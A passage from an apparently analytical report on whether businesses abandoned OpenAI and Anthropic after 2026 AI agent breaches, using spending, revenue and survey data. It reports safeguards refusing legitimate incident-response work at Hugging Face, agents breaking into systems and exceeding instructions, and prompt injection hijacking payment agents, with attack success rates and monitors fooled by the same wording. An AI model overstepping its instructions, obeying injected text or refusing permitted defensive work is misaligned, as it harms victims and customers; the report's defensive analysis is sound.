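Worried businesses could also have turned to open models, which they can run on servers they control. Ramp estimates the use of open models from payments to platforms that serve many models, though these platforms also sell access to closed ones. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), the share of AI-buying businesses that used such platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, or about a quarter of a percentage point a month. It kept rising at about the same pace, to 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August. Few of these businesses had left the big developers, since 96% also paid OpenAI, Anthropic or both.

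SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI, was the fastest-growing developer in the autumn. Its share of Ramp's businesses rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) attributes the growth to a strong coding product and a popular agent, and doesn't mention security.

### How much they spent

A business that cuts its spending on a developer by 90% still counts as a customer in Ramp's shares. This matters because 1% of businesses account for about 80% of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp's lead economist Kharazian (2026) found that 16% of businesses paid both developers in January, up from 8% a year earlier. These businesses can move sensitive work from one developer to the other without closing an account.

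Spending stalled after July. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that the median monthly spend of the top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. Ramp later raised its estimates for every month after adding more vendors, but September was still 3% below July. Spending on tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for heavy use, hardly grew in August or September, then rose in October by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic.

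Security concerns are unlikely to explain most of the stall in spending, because businesses that had lost confidence in AI agents would have run them less, and the number of tokens businesses used kept rising. Ramp attributes the stall mainly to lower prices. OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices over the summer, and the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early autumn. Some companies had also made cheaper models the default for their staff.

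Businesses also seem to have given AI more contact with their customers during these months. Customer service and support teams' share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, although engineering teams still accounted for 72%. Ramp thinks some of these teams' spending may be for chatbots. A hijacked or mistaken agent can do visible damage when it deals with customers.

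Payment data would not show one likely reaction to the breaches. A security team could let its engineers keep using Claude but remove Claude's access to production systems, or require a person to approve each action. The bill might stay the same or even rise. Ramp reported in a note on 30 November that most AI spending still goes to work that people direct and supervise. Supervision reduces the risk from an agent that exceeds its instructions, which may be part of the reason these customers stayed.

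### What the developers earned

Anthropic's accounts became public when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies must submit before selling shares to the public in the United States. An amended version gave revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). First-half revenue was $16.29 billion, which implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, so revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reported that the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss.

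Anthropic's revenue growth may have nearly stopped during the third quarter. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported in August that the company's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualized revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so July's revenue would have been about $5.4 billion. If so, August and September must have averaged about $5.8 billion, only about 6% more than July, after a second quarter that averaged $3.9 billion a month. This estimate is uncertain, because the reported figure might count sales through cloud companies differently from the accounts, or reflect only the last weeks of July. But it fits the flat token spending that Ramp saw in August and September.

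The timing is consistent with the theory that Anthropic lost business because of its 30 July disclosure. People who follow the company closely had other explanations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI, blamed unpopular models, the impressive launch of GPT-6 Astra and perhaps the summer season. He also mentioned problems with the data retention rules for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest widely available model at the time, but he didn't list the breaches. Data retention is one of the few explanations that involve how a developer handles its customers' data, whereas the breaches harmed outsiders.

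By contrast, OpenAI's reported revenue rose. Press reports put the annualized figure above $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September. A rise of up to 75% in six weeks would mean that the developer behind the year's most notorious breach was growing faster than ever. That is hard to reconcile with Ramp's finding that businesses' token spending was flat, even allowing for OpenAI's large consumer business, and the two revenue reports may have counted different things. They are weak evidence that OpenAI's growth sped up, but they give no sign that it slowed.

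The number of Anthropic customers spending more than $1 million a year also rose, from about 500 in February to 1,000 in April and 1,900 by October, according to Big Technology. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that for every $100 customers spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, after accounting for those who spent less or left.

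Neither number is enough to tell whether customers left in August. If 100 customers each spent $1 last year, and 20 of them leave while the other 80 raise their spending to $11.25 each, net retention is still 900%. The counts of large customers are based on spending over the past 12 months, so a company that spent $1.5 million by July and then left would still have been counted at the end of September. Gross retention, which ignores increases in spending and counts only losses, would be far more useful, particularly if a developer published it by quarter.

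The largest buyers matter most, since five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that large customers could cut or stop their spending, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Ramp keeps its customers anonymous, so it couldn't name a company that left over security. Companies that have talked publicly about changing their use of AI mostly give other reasons. Uber's technology chief, for example, said the company had used up its AI budget for 2026. Companies have little reason to announce that they found a supplier unsafe, especially while they are still removing its software, so the lack of a prominent public departure is weak evidence that large customers stayed.

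### When the government blocked Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's customers also faced an interruption in supply in June, when the US government briefly blocked Claude Fable 5 just as Anthropic was releasing it. The block tested a different kind of dependability from the breaches disclosed in July, because businesses that build on a model need to know it will stay available.

Anthropic's share of businesses on Ramp rose by 1.4 percentage points that month, while OpenAI's fell by 0.1, so the interruption did not drive customers to OpenAI. But the model had only just come out, and few customers could have already relied on it for important systems. A month without the older Claude models that companies used every day would have been a much harder test of whether customers would stay.

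The order may also have made companies reluctant to adopt Fable 5 once it returned. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* found that a month after its release, the model made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Ramp thinks the problem was price, since Fable 5 cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also very capable. Anthropic's 20% price cut in November, when it released a successor, Fable 5.2, is consistent with this view. However, the data don't distinguish buyers who found the model too expensive from those who feared losing it again.

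Foreign customers had more reason to worry, because another country's government had shown that it could cut off their supplier. Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who thought they might gradually move to domestic suppliers, but said Europe had no real competitor to the American models. Ramp's index covers American businesses, so it can't show whether this happened. Less than 1% of the businesses it covers paid Mistral, the leading French developer, and the share was also below 1% among multinationals with offices in Europe.

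Customers also seem to tolerate ordinary outages. The Decoder (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's index for the first time in April, by 34.4% to 32.3% on the old method, even though users were complaining about Claude's outages. Customers who tolerate outages to get a more capable product may still count them against it, and Anthropic might have grown faster without the outages.

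### Why the evidence can't settle the question

A natural experiment on whether customers left would need a comparable developer that had no security failures. But the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic became public within three weeks of each other, and Meta and Google also had incidents in 2026. A security chief who wanted to leave OpenAI in August would have found that Anthropic, the leading alternative, had just disclosed three breaches. Customers may have concluded that every frontier developer had the same problem, in which case the failures gave them no reason to prefer one over another. They might have slowed their spending on all of them, but falling prices and the summer season would also have slowed spending.

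The models themselves were also changing, which makes any loss of customers from the breaches hard to measure. OpenAI's best month in Ramp's index was September, when it gained 1.1 points and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. The launch could have added 1.1 points while the breaches had no effect, or it could have added 1.5 points while lingering worries about Hugging Face took away 0.4. Telling these apart would require a comparison group of similar buyers who never heard about the breaches or never had access to Astra.

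Annual contracts may also have kept customers from leaving, but they probably explain less than one would expect. A company that has committed to a year of spending may wait for the renewal. However, Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for usage, so a worried customer can spend less without cancelling. Businesses that had signed or seen contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic told Ramp that these rarely assumed higher spending than normal, and that when they did, the developers gave discounts in return.

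The work involved in changing models is a better explanation. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reported a survey that VentureBeat ran in October among people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. It asked whether their company had replaced the model inside a working AI system in the past year while keeping the rest of the system, and 47% said yes. Of these:

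- 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model, and 36% needed more than a month.
- 13% said that it took almost no effort.
- 45% saw performance drop and had to rework the system, or went back to the old model.

Engineers write instructions, tools and tests for a particular model, and a new model may behave differently with the same ones. PayPal found that when it customized a model with extra training, it had to repeat the work for each replacement. An engineering executive at Upwork, a freelancing marketplace, said he would happily let a small model finish a coding exercise that a larger one had started, but would probably stick with the model he had in a live system. Companies can buy software that switches models with a single line of code, but they may still have to adapt their instructions, tools and tests to the new model.

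A company that decided on 1 August to replace its model might therefore not have finished choosing, testing and switching to a new one until September or October. It would probably also have paid both suppliers in the meantime, raising the new supplier's share in Ramp's index before lowering the old one's. The survey may overstate how easily customers leave, because replacing one Claude model with a newer one also counts as a swap. Still, nearly half the companies had managed a swap within a year. If the July disclosures had persuaded many to change developers, the first departures should have begun to appear by October, but Anthropic had one of its better months then and OpenAI's share held steady.

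The cost of switching also determines how large a security problem has to be before leaving makes sense. Suppose changing models costs the importer $12,000, about a month of an engineer's time. Halving its risk of theft was worth only $400 a year, so the change would take 30 years to pay for itself. The bank with 1,000 such agents would save $400,000 a year and could justify a much more expensive change. Both calculations assume that the new developer's agent is harder to hijack, and customers could learn very little about that from the breaches disclosed in July.

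### Earlier failures at software companies

Failures at older software companies are easier to study because years have passed and the companies were already publicly traded. In December 2020, it emerged that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose software manages corporate networks, and that up to 18,000 customers had installed it. The share price fell by about 40% within about a week, but the proportion of customers renewing their maintenance contracts slipped by only a few points the next year, from a little over 90%.

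Okta, which manages logins for other companies, had a breach of its customer support system in October 2023, and its shares fell by about 12% in a day. Its net revenue retention declined from about 120% in January 2023 to about 111% a year later, but most of that decline came before the breach, when many companies were cutting their software budgets. Comparing only the figures from before and after the breach would therefore overstate its effect, and there is the same risk in interpreting Anthropic's third quarter.

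In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike had a reliability failure when it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Its shares lost more than a third of their value in about two weeks but had recovered by early 2025. It reported gross retention of about 97% in the following quarters, almost unchanged. It kept customers partly by offering them extra products and more flexible terms, so some of the cost of the failure was slower growth in what each customer paid.

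These companies harmed their own customers, and most of those customers stayed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents harmed outsiders, so it would have been surprising if their customers had left in much greater numbers. Investors may have been just as untroubled. Neither developer's shares were publicly traded in July, but Anthropic's accounts contain a rough substitute for a share price, because the company must record a loss when a rise in its valuation increases the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. It reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter but an operating loss of only $567 million, which suggests that its valuation kept rising after the breaches.

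Security failures can also hurt a developer financially without driving customers away. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, listed legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs and slower deployments alongside damage to customers' trust. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited the year's cybersecurity incidents among the risks in its prospectus. Anthropic also told investors that its success depended in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Customers' purchases between July and October suggest that capability did matter more to its success than the security incidents.

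## How do developers use security and reliability to set their products apart?

Few businesses left OpenAI or Anthropic after the security failures of July 2026, but developers still advertise security and reliability and keep adding features meant to provide them. A feature's price suggests how much its developer thinks customers will pay for it. The table gives one example of each main kind of feature.

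| Feature | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Published resistance to prompt injection | Anthropic's test results for Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Nothing extra |
| Restricted mode for risky work | OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, February 2026 | Nothing extra, and on free accounts too since June |
| Data-retention terms | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, September 2026 | Nothing extra for eligible organizations, which pay for their own storage |
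| Uptime commitment | OpenAI's Scale Tier, 2025 | Customers buy capacity in advance |
| Indemnity | Google's promise to defend customers in copyright suits, October 2023 | Nothing extra on the business services it covers |
| Administrator controls | Microsoft's Agent 365, May 2026 | $15 per user per month |
| Access for vetted customers | Anthropic's Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Free credits at first, then $25 per million tokens of input |

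### Features that cost nothing extra

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it claimed that the model was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other leading model, and it published test results beside those of rivals. It offered this resistance as a reason to choose the model while cutting the price per token to a third of the previous Opus model's. In December 2025, Google described a different defense for the agent in its Chrome browser. A second model, which never reads the web page, checks each action the agent proposes, so text hidden in the page can't directly influence the check. Google doesn't sell this check separately.

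Developers have good reasons not to charge extra for protection against hijacking. A company that sold an easily hijacked agent for $1,000 a month and a resistant one for $1,400 would be admitting that its standard product was unsafe. It would also have to maintain the weaker version just to offer a lower-priced option.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits what an attacker can gain from a successful prompt injection by removing some of the assistant's abilities. With the mode on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones, and Deep Research and Agent Mode stop working. In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI described it as a setting for a small group of security-conscious users, such as executives, and offered it first on plans for large companies, schools and healthcare. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, welcomed the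 change in *OpenAI Help*. Willison calls a system that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out a "lethal trifecta", and Lockdown Mode blocks most of the ways to send information out.

The importer couldn't run its accounts agent in this mode. On personal accounts and small-business plans, Lockdown Mode blocks live connections to other apps and any action that changes something in them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026). The assistant could read invoices that the clerk uploaded, but it couldn't pay them. The thief's hidden sentence could still affect its answers, and if the assistant told the clerk that a supplier had changed banks, the clerk might send the money.

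Administrators of larger accounts can choose which apps and actions stay available in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, that users lose some useful features in exchange for the protection. It extended the mode to free accounts less than four months after the launch.

### Features that customers pay for

Developers charge for dependable service. In 2025 OpenAI's Scale Tier let customers buy processing capacity in advance with 99.9% uptime guaranteed, and Anthropic's Priority Tier aimed for 99.5%. Over a 30-day month, those figures allow about 43 minutes and 3.6 hours of downtime. Microsoft and Google include uptime guarantees in their cloud contracts. Customers can easily check these promises because they notice when a service stops, but the usual remedy is only a credit on the bill. If an importer's AI agent goes down on the day payments are due, a 10%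 credit on a $1,000 bill gives the importer $100, however much the delay cost.

Microsoft has gone furthest in charging for security itself. Agent 365 lets a company's IT staff see which agents are running, control what they can reach and monitor what they do in one place. It also covers agents built with other companies' tools. It went on general sale on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user per month, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Agent 365 Goes Live as Company Unveils E7 Suite* (2026). An importer with 20 office workers would pay $300 a month, about nine times the $33 a month it would gain by halving its risk of theft. The bank with 1,000 agents would save $400,000 a year, enough to buy Agent 365 for more than 2,000 employees.

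Agent 365's list price probably overstates what customers pay, because Microsoft also sells it in a bundle called E7. SAMexpert, a licensing adviser, puts the bundle at $99 per user per month, against $60 for E5, the suite below it. The extra $39 covers the Copilot assistant ($30 if bought alone), the Entra Suite of identity and network controls ($12) and Agent 365 ($15). A company that wanted Copilot anyway would therefore get both security products for $9, a third of their combined list price. Directions on Microsoft (2026), another independent adviser, calculates the discount on the added products at 28%. E7's sales don't measure how much customers value agent security, since many may be buying the bundle for Copilot.

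Other developers mostly include such controls in larger subscriptions. Google built tools for supervising agents into Gemini Enterprise, a workplace subscription launched in October 2025 at $30 per user per month for large companies. OpenAI includes permissions by job role and audit logs in its enterprise plans. Large customers pay for these features as part of a higher-priced plan, so again security has no separate price.

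### The contest over customers' data

The contest over data retention shows how one developer's security policy can give a rival an opening. Under zero data retention, a developer keeps neither a customer's prompt nor the answer after returning it. Banks and law firms often want this because they have to control who holds their records. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective, warns that the term covers several separate promises with different conditions. For example, OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse.

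On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* justified the change on the grounds that attackers can spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so that each request looks harmless and only the pattern reveals the attack. Someone using a login stolen from a bank is also hard to detect from single requests. The change affected only organizations that had arranged for zero retention, since Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations.

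Many of those organizations objected. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quoted an anonymous adviser to companies who said many of them had an "almost allergic reaction". PYMNTS's *Anthropic's 30-Day Data Policy Exposes Enterprise AI Governance Gaps* reported that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new model while it reviewed the rule. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reported that Nvidia kept Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and that the consulting firm Booz Allen barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for security work on proprietary software. Microsoft and Nvidia sell alternatives to Anthropic's models, so their caution also served their commercial interests.

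A large American utility cancelled a planned test of whether Fable could run its core power systems when Anthropic refused to promise permanent zero data retention, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relied on reporting by The Information. This is rare direct evidence of a developer losing business over a security policy.

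Anthropic had written in a risk report that the policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI, its main competitor, didn't follow, and on 19 August promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests and reports to OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem it finds. OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it to appeal a decision.

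Thirteen days later Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers still have to keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but can store them in their own cloud under their own encryption keys. Automated systems scan the records and alert both the customer's staff and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't see the data behind the alert. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could have zero retention on the Fable models.

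Anthropic was probably not just reacting to OpenAI's announcement. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, and that eight members of a group representing large banks and other critical companies spent months on the design. But Anthropic's warning about competitors suggests that the risk of losing customers gave it a reason to hurry.

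Neither developer charges for its solution. Anthropic's customers pay a cloud company for storage, which Anthropic expects to cost very little, and must provide staff to handle the alerts. A public beta began in November. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reported that the alert files do not contain prompts or answers.

Google offers zero data retention under certain conditions, according to Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data*. Microsoft sells a stronger version for more money, running models on isolated servers that send nothing to the models' developers, though Tom's Hardware noted that the approach is costly. Some large customers evidently will pay for control over their data, but they may pay the company that hosts the model instead of the one that trained it.

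### Which features give a lasting advantage

A security feature can set a developer apart for long only if customers value it and can see that it works, and rivals can't quickly copy it. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) suggested that privacy could become AI's next competitive moat, a lead that rivals struggle to overcome. Customers value zero retention, but it hasn't been hard to match. Less than three months after Anthropic withdrew zero retention, both leading developers had responded. OpenAI's share of Ramp's businesses barely moved over July and August, so it doesn't seem to have won many of them during the gap. However, few of those businesses would have had a zero-retention contract.

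Rivals copied indemnities almost as quickly. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output, provided that they had used its built-in filters. Google made a similar promise in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. After that, a developer without an indemnity would have had to explain why, but offering one was unlikely to win many customers. These promises cover copyright claims rather than theft, so they wouldn't repay the importer the $40,000 that a thief took.

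Resistance to prompt injection is harder to copy than contract terms because it depends partly on how a developer trains its model. It is also much harder for buyers to assess, since they have to rely largely on the developer's own figures. A developer could therefore keep a lead for months and still win few customers.

Microsoft has a different advantage because many companies already use its software to manage employees' logins and can extend the same system to AI agents. Cloud companies also benefit from having existing customers. If a bank lets Anthropic hold its data, it has to notify its own customers and change contracts. It avoids much of that work by keeping the data with a cloud company it already uses. On Amazon's Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company also runs the safeguards. A developer that makes its product easier for a bank to approve may therefore strengthen the cloud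 company's position as well as its own.

Once a group of customers requires a feature, a developer that lacks it can lose the whole group. The banks had effectively set the standard Anthropic had to meet, and Wells Fargo said the new system gave it exactly what it had asked for.

### Who earns the money spent on protection

Businesses can also protect their agents without relying on the developer. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked more than 300 security professionals how their organizations secure AI, and published the results as the AI Security Decisions Report. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (2026), Zeltser gives the order:

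1. general-purpose security tools and processes they already had
2. security features built in by AI developers and cloud companies
3. controls they built themselves
4. specialist AI security products

The survey's respondents volunteered, and the ranking reflects how often they used each kind of protection, not how much they spent on it. Zeltser and Yu promote a catalog of AI security tools, so they have no obvious reason to rank specialist products last. One explanation for the ranking, according to Latio's *AI Security Market Report* (2025), is that existing tools in nearly every category do something similar to what start-ups sell.

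Existing tools may not cover agents well. The assets least likely to have dedicated controls were the software that connects a model to its tools, an agent's prompts and retrieved material, and its credentials. Respondents worried most about the last two. For example, if the importer's agent used a valid login to pay a thief, the company's antivirus software would have nothing to flag.

Unclear responsibility is another obstacle to spending. At fewer than half of the organizations, the chief information security officer or a central security team was primarily responsible for AI security. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared responsibility with nobody in charge, and another one in eight said their organization hadn't decided who was responsible. Developers may struggle to sell security features to companies where nobody is responsible for buying them.

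Other companies want protection that they control. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) describes a VentureBeat survey of 107 companies about the platforms they use to coordinate agents. Companies ran several platforms at once and wanted to impose their own controls partly because they doubted vendors' security and permissions. 53% expected to manage their agents through a mixture of their own and outside systems by the end of 2026, while 14% expected to leave this to a provider.

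The survey also shows priorities better than ratings of "very important" do, because each respondent appears to have picked one main consideration. Flexibility came first at 29%, followed by security and permissions at 17%, and reliability and control over agents at 15% each. Only 10% chose a close fit with a leading model, and 4% chose total cost. But the respondents were choosing software to manage agents, and might put capability first when choosing a model. The spending figures are also unstable. Monitoring and security together took the largest share of new investment for 61% of respondents in August, but tools for designing workflows had led a month earlier.

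Investors expect security and reliability to become a large business of their own. The Economist reported in August that the share prices of Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the two biggest cybersecurity companies, had roughly doubled since January. Start-ups selling a "trust layer" for agents have also raised money. Cyera, which sells protection against data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, quadrupled its valuation to $12 billion in 18 months. Scaled Cognition, which raised $100 million, trains its own models to be reliable, so it competes directly with the large developers.

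Those valuations reflect hopes about future sales, and competition could prevent many start-ups from making those sales. Software Analyst's *The Convergence of AI and Data Security* profiled 15 companies selling platforms to defend agents and called them only a representative sample of the market. The survey by Zeltser and Yu suggests that established suppliers such as Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike can sell more easily, since their customers turn first to the tools they already have. Some AI developers will also earn money from selling security. Google's parent, Alphabet, bought the security company Wiz for $32 billion, and Microsoft charges its $15 whichever developer's model an agent uses.

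### How outside protection changes the developer's incentive

A monitoring tool can reduce the value of a more secure agent. Halving the risk of theft was worth $400 a year to the importer. If the importer buys a tool that stops three-quarters of fraudulent payments, halving the risk is worth only $100. The importer's expected yearly loss is p × (1 − c) × L, where p is the yearly chance of a fraudulent payment, c is the share of these payments that the tool stops and L is the loss if one gets through. Lowering p therefore saves less when c is higher.

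The tool could also make agent security more valuable by persuading the importer to give the agent more to do. Cyera told The Economist that a lack of trust had stalled the adoption of AI. If the importer felt safe enough to let the agent handle payments of up to $400,000, a successful theft could cost ten times as much. Even with the tool, the importer's expected loss would be $2,000, and halving the chance of a hijacking would be worth $1,000. In economists' terms, outside protection is probably a substitute for agent security (it reduces demand for it) at companies that keep using agents as they do now, and a complement (it increases demand) at those that expand what agents are allowed to do.

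These sums assume that the tool catches the same share of attacks whichever agent the importer uses. Many such tools use a language model to judge whether an instruction is malicious, and wording that fools the agent may also fool the tool. If the tool stopped only a quarter of the attacks that got past the agent, halving the chance of a hijacking would still be worth $300 a year. Adding a tool can also leave the importer unsure which supplier to replace after a theft, because the developer can blame the tool and the tool's maker can blame the agent.

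### Restrictions that drive customers away

Some safeguards make a product worse for paying customers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own servers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending the attackers' data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

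Fortune (2026) later identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as models that had refused much of the work. According to the Finnish outlet ETN, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki in November that the company had tried several models, and that an open one had the further advantage that staff could adapt it. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it benefits when people use them. But it also said that the episode was not an argument against safety measures, and its account of the refusals is plausible, since the log would have looked much like an attack in progress. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack. Companies that follow this advice have less need for a commercial developer in an emergency.

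Lockdown Mode and administrator controls protect the customer, who decides when to use them. Refusals mainly protect third parties, such as the companies that an attacker would target, and the customer can't switch them off. An honest customer gains little from refusals and is refused help whenever a safeguard mistakes it for a criminal. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, a safeguard that blocks 99% of attacks and 0.5% of legitimate requests will turn away about 50 honest requests for every attack it stops. An importer asking about invoices would almost never be refused, but a security team studying hacking tools would be refused far more often than the average customer.

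Restrictions that protect the customer are easier to sell than those that protect outsiders, but a developer can make the second kind more acceptable by letting customers share the benefit. Anthropic's original retention rule protected outsiders from misuse of its models, though it could also have caught thieves using a customer's login. The new version sends the alerts to the customer's security team, which can use them to find stolen passwords and agents that exceed their instructions. Some security specialists had defended the original rule. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Global Security Mag that keeping logs is a basic part of security, and Steven Swift of Suzu Labs expected customers to get used to the 30-day period. Swift was partly right in that Anthropic kept the 30-day period, but it had to let customers hold the records.

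A developer can vet customers and sell them a capability it withholds from everyone else. In April Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, to members of Project Glasswing, who could use it to test and repair important software. FIS, a financial technology company, used this access to test Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems. After their free credits ran out, members were to pay five times the price of Anthropic's Opus model. The higher price was for the model's capability, but vetting let Anthropic sell that capability without also selling it to criminals. A defender in Hugging Face's position would need approval before an attack began, because it couldn't wait for a background check while intruders were inside its network.

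## Can buyers tell which agent is more secure?

An importer choosing between two AI agents can compare their prices and try both on last month's invoices, but it has no comparable way to find out how each would respond to a thief. Each agent's developer knows more because its staff attack the model before releasing it. Economists call this gap between what the seller and the buyer know an information asymmetry, and it can drive good products off the market.

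### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof explained how good products can leave a market when buyers can't judge quality. His example was used cars. The owner of a car knows whether it is a lemon, a car that keeps breaking down, but a buyer can't tell. Buyers therefore offer one price for all cars of the same model and age, based on their average quality. That price is too low for people with good cars, and some decide not to sell. The average quality of the remaining cars falls, buyers lower their offers, and more good cars leave the market.

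Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that buyers of security software won't pay extra for strong protection if they can't tell it from weak protection. A company that spends more on protection therefore can't recover the cost.

The same thing could happen with AI agents. Suppose that half the agents on the market are secure and half are insecure, with these values:

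| | Secure agent | Insecure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to a buyer | 100 | 60 |
| Cost to supply | 85 | 50 |
| Gain from a sale | 15 | 10 |

If buyers could tell secure agents from insecure ones, both kinds would sell. When they can't, they expect an agent to be worth 80 on average, so they pay at most 80. The secure seller would lose 5 on every sale, so it withdraws. Buyers then realize that only insecure agents are left and pay no more than 60. Secure agents go unsold, even though a buyer and a secure seller would both have gained from a sale at 92.

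This result depends on the share of secure agents, s. The average agent is worth 60 + 40s, which reaches 85 when s is 62.5%. Above that share, the secure seller can stay in business even though buyers can't tell which agents are secure.

Even a rough test of security could correct the market failure, as long as sellers of insecure agents can't learn to pass it. Suppose a test passes 90% of secure agents and 10% of insecure ones. With equal numbers of each, 90% of the agents that pass are secure, so a buyer would pay up to 96 for one. A test that classified each kind correctly only 63% of the time would still raise the price to just above 85.

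AI agents differ from the example in two ways. Akerlof's car owner knows about the car's faults, but Anderson and Tyler Moore pointed out in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that software companies often don't know how secure their own products are. An AI developer may likewise not learn that its model is vulnerable until someone invents a new attack. The example also adds 35 to the cost of every secure sale, whereas training a model to resist attacks costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million. This may be why the developers of more secure models have stayed in the market. But as the lemons argument would predict, they charge nothing extra for resistance to prompt injection.

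### What developers publish

Developers report attacks on their own models in system cards, the documents on tests and risks that they publish with a model. Anthropic's are unusually detailed. The figures below come from VentureBeat's reports on two of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards are protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

| Model | What the agent was using | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacker's success rate |
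|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 1 | Off | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 1 | On | 0.5% |

A salesperson could truthfully quote either 0% or 78.6% for Opus 4.6. If the importer's agent pays invoices by operating a bank's website, the coding result is almost useless to the importer. The importer also needs to know whether the version it is buying includes the safeguards, since another company's software may call the same model without them.

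OpenAI's tests differ from Anthropic's. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, OpenAI hid known attacks in the output of connectors, which link a model to apps such as email, and of other tools. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 system card in April 2026 covered only known attacks on connectors and gave a robustness score, where higher is better. Subtracting that score from 100 gives an attack success rate, but buyers still couldn't compare it with Anthropic's. A developer can train its model against known attacks, but an attacker can try something new after each failure.

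An agent's security also depends on how an attack reaches it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through the chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content. The thief's invoice would reach the importer's agent by the second route.

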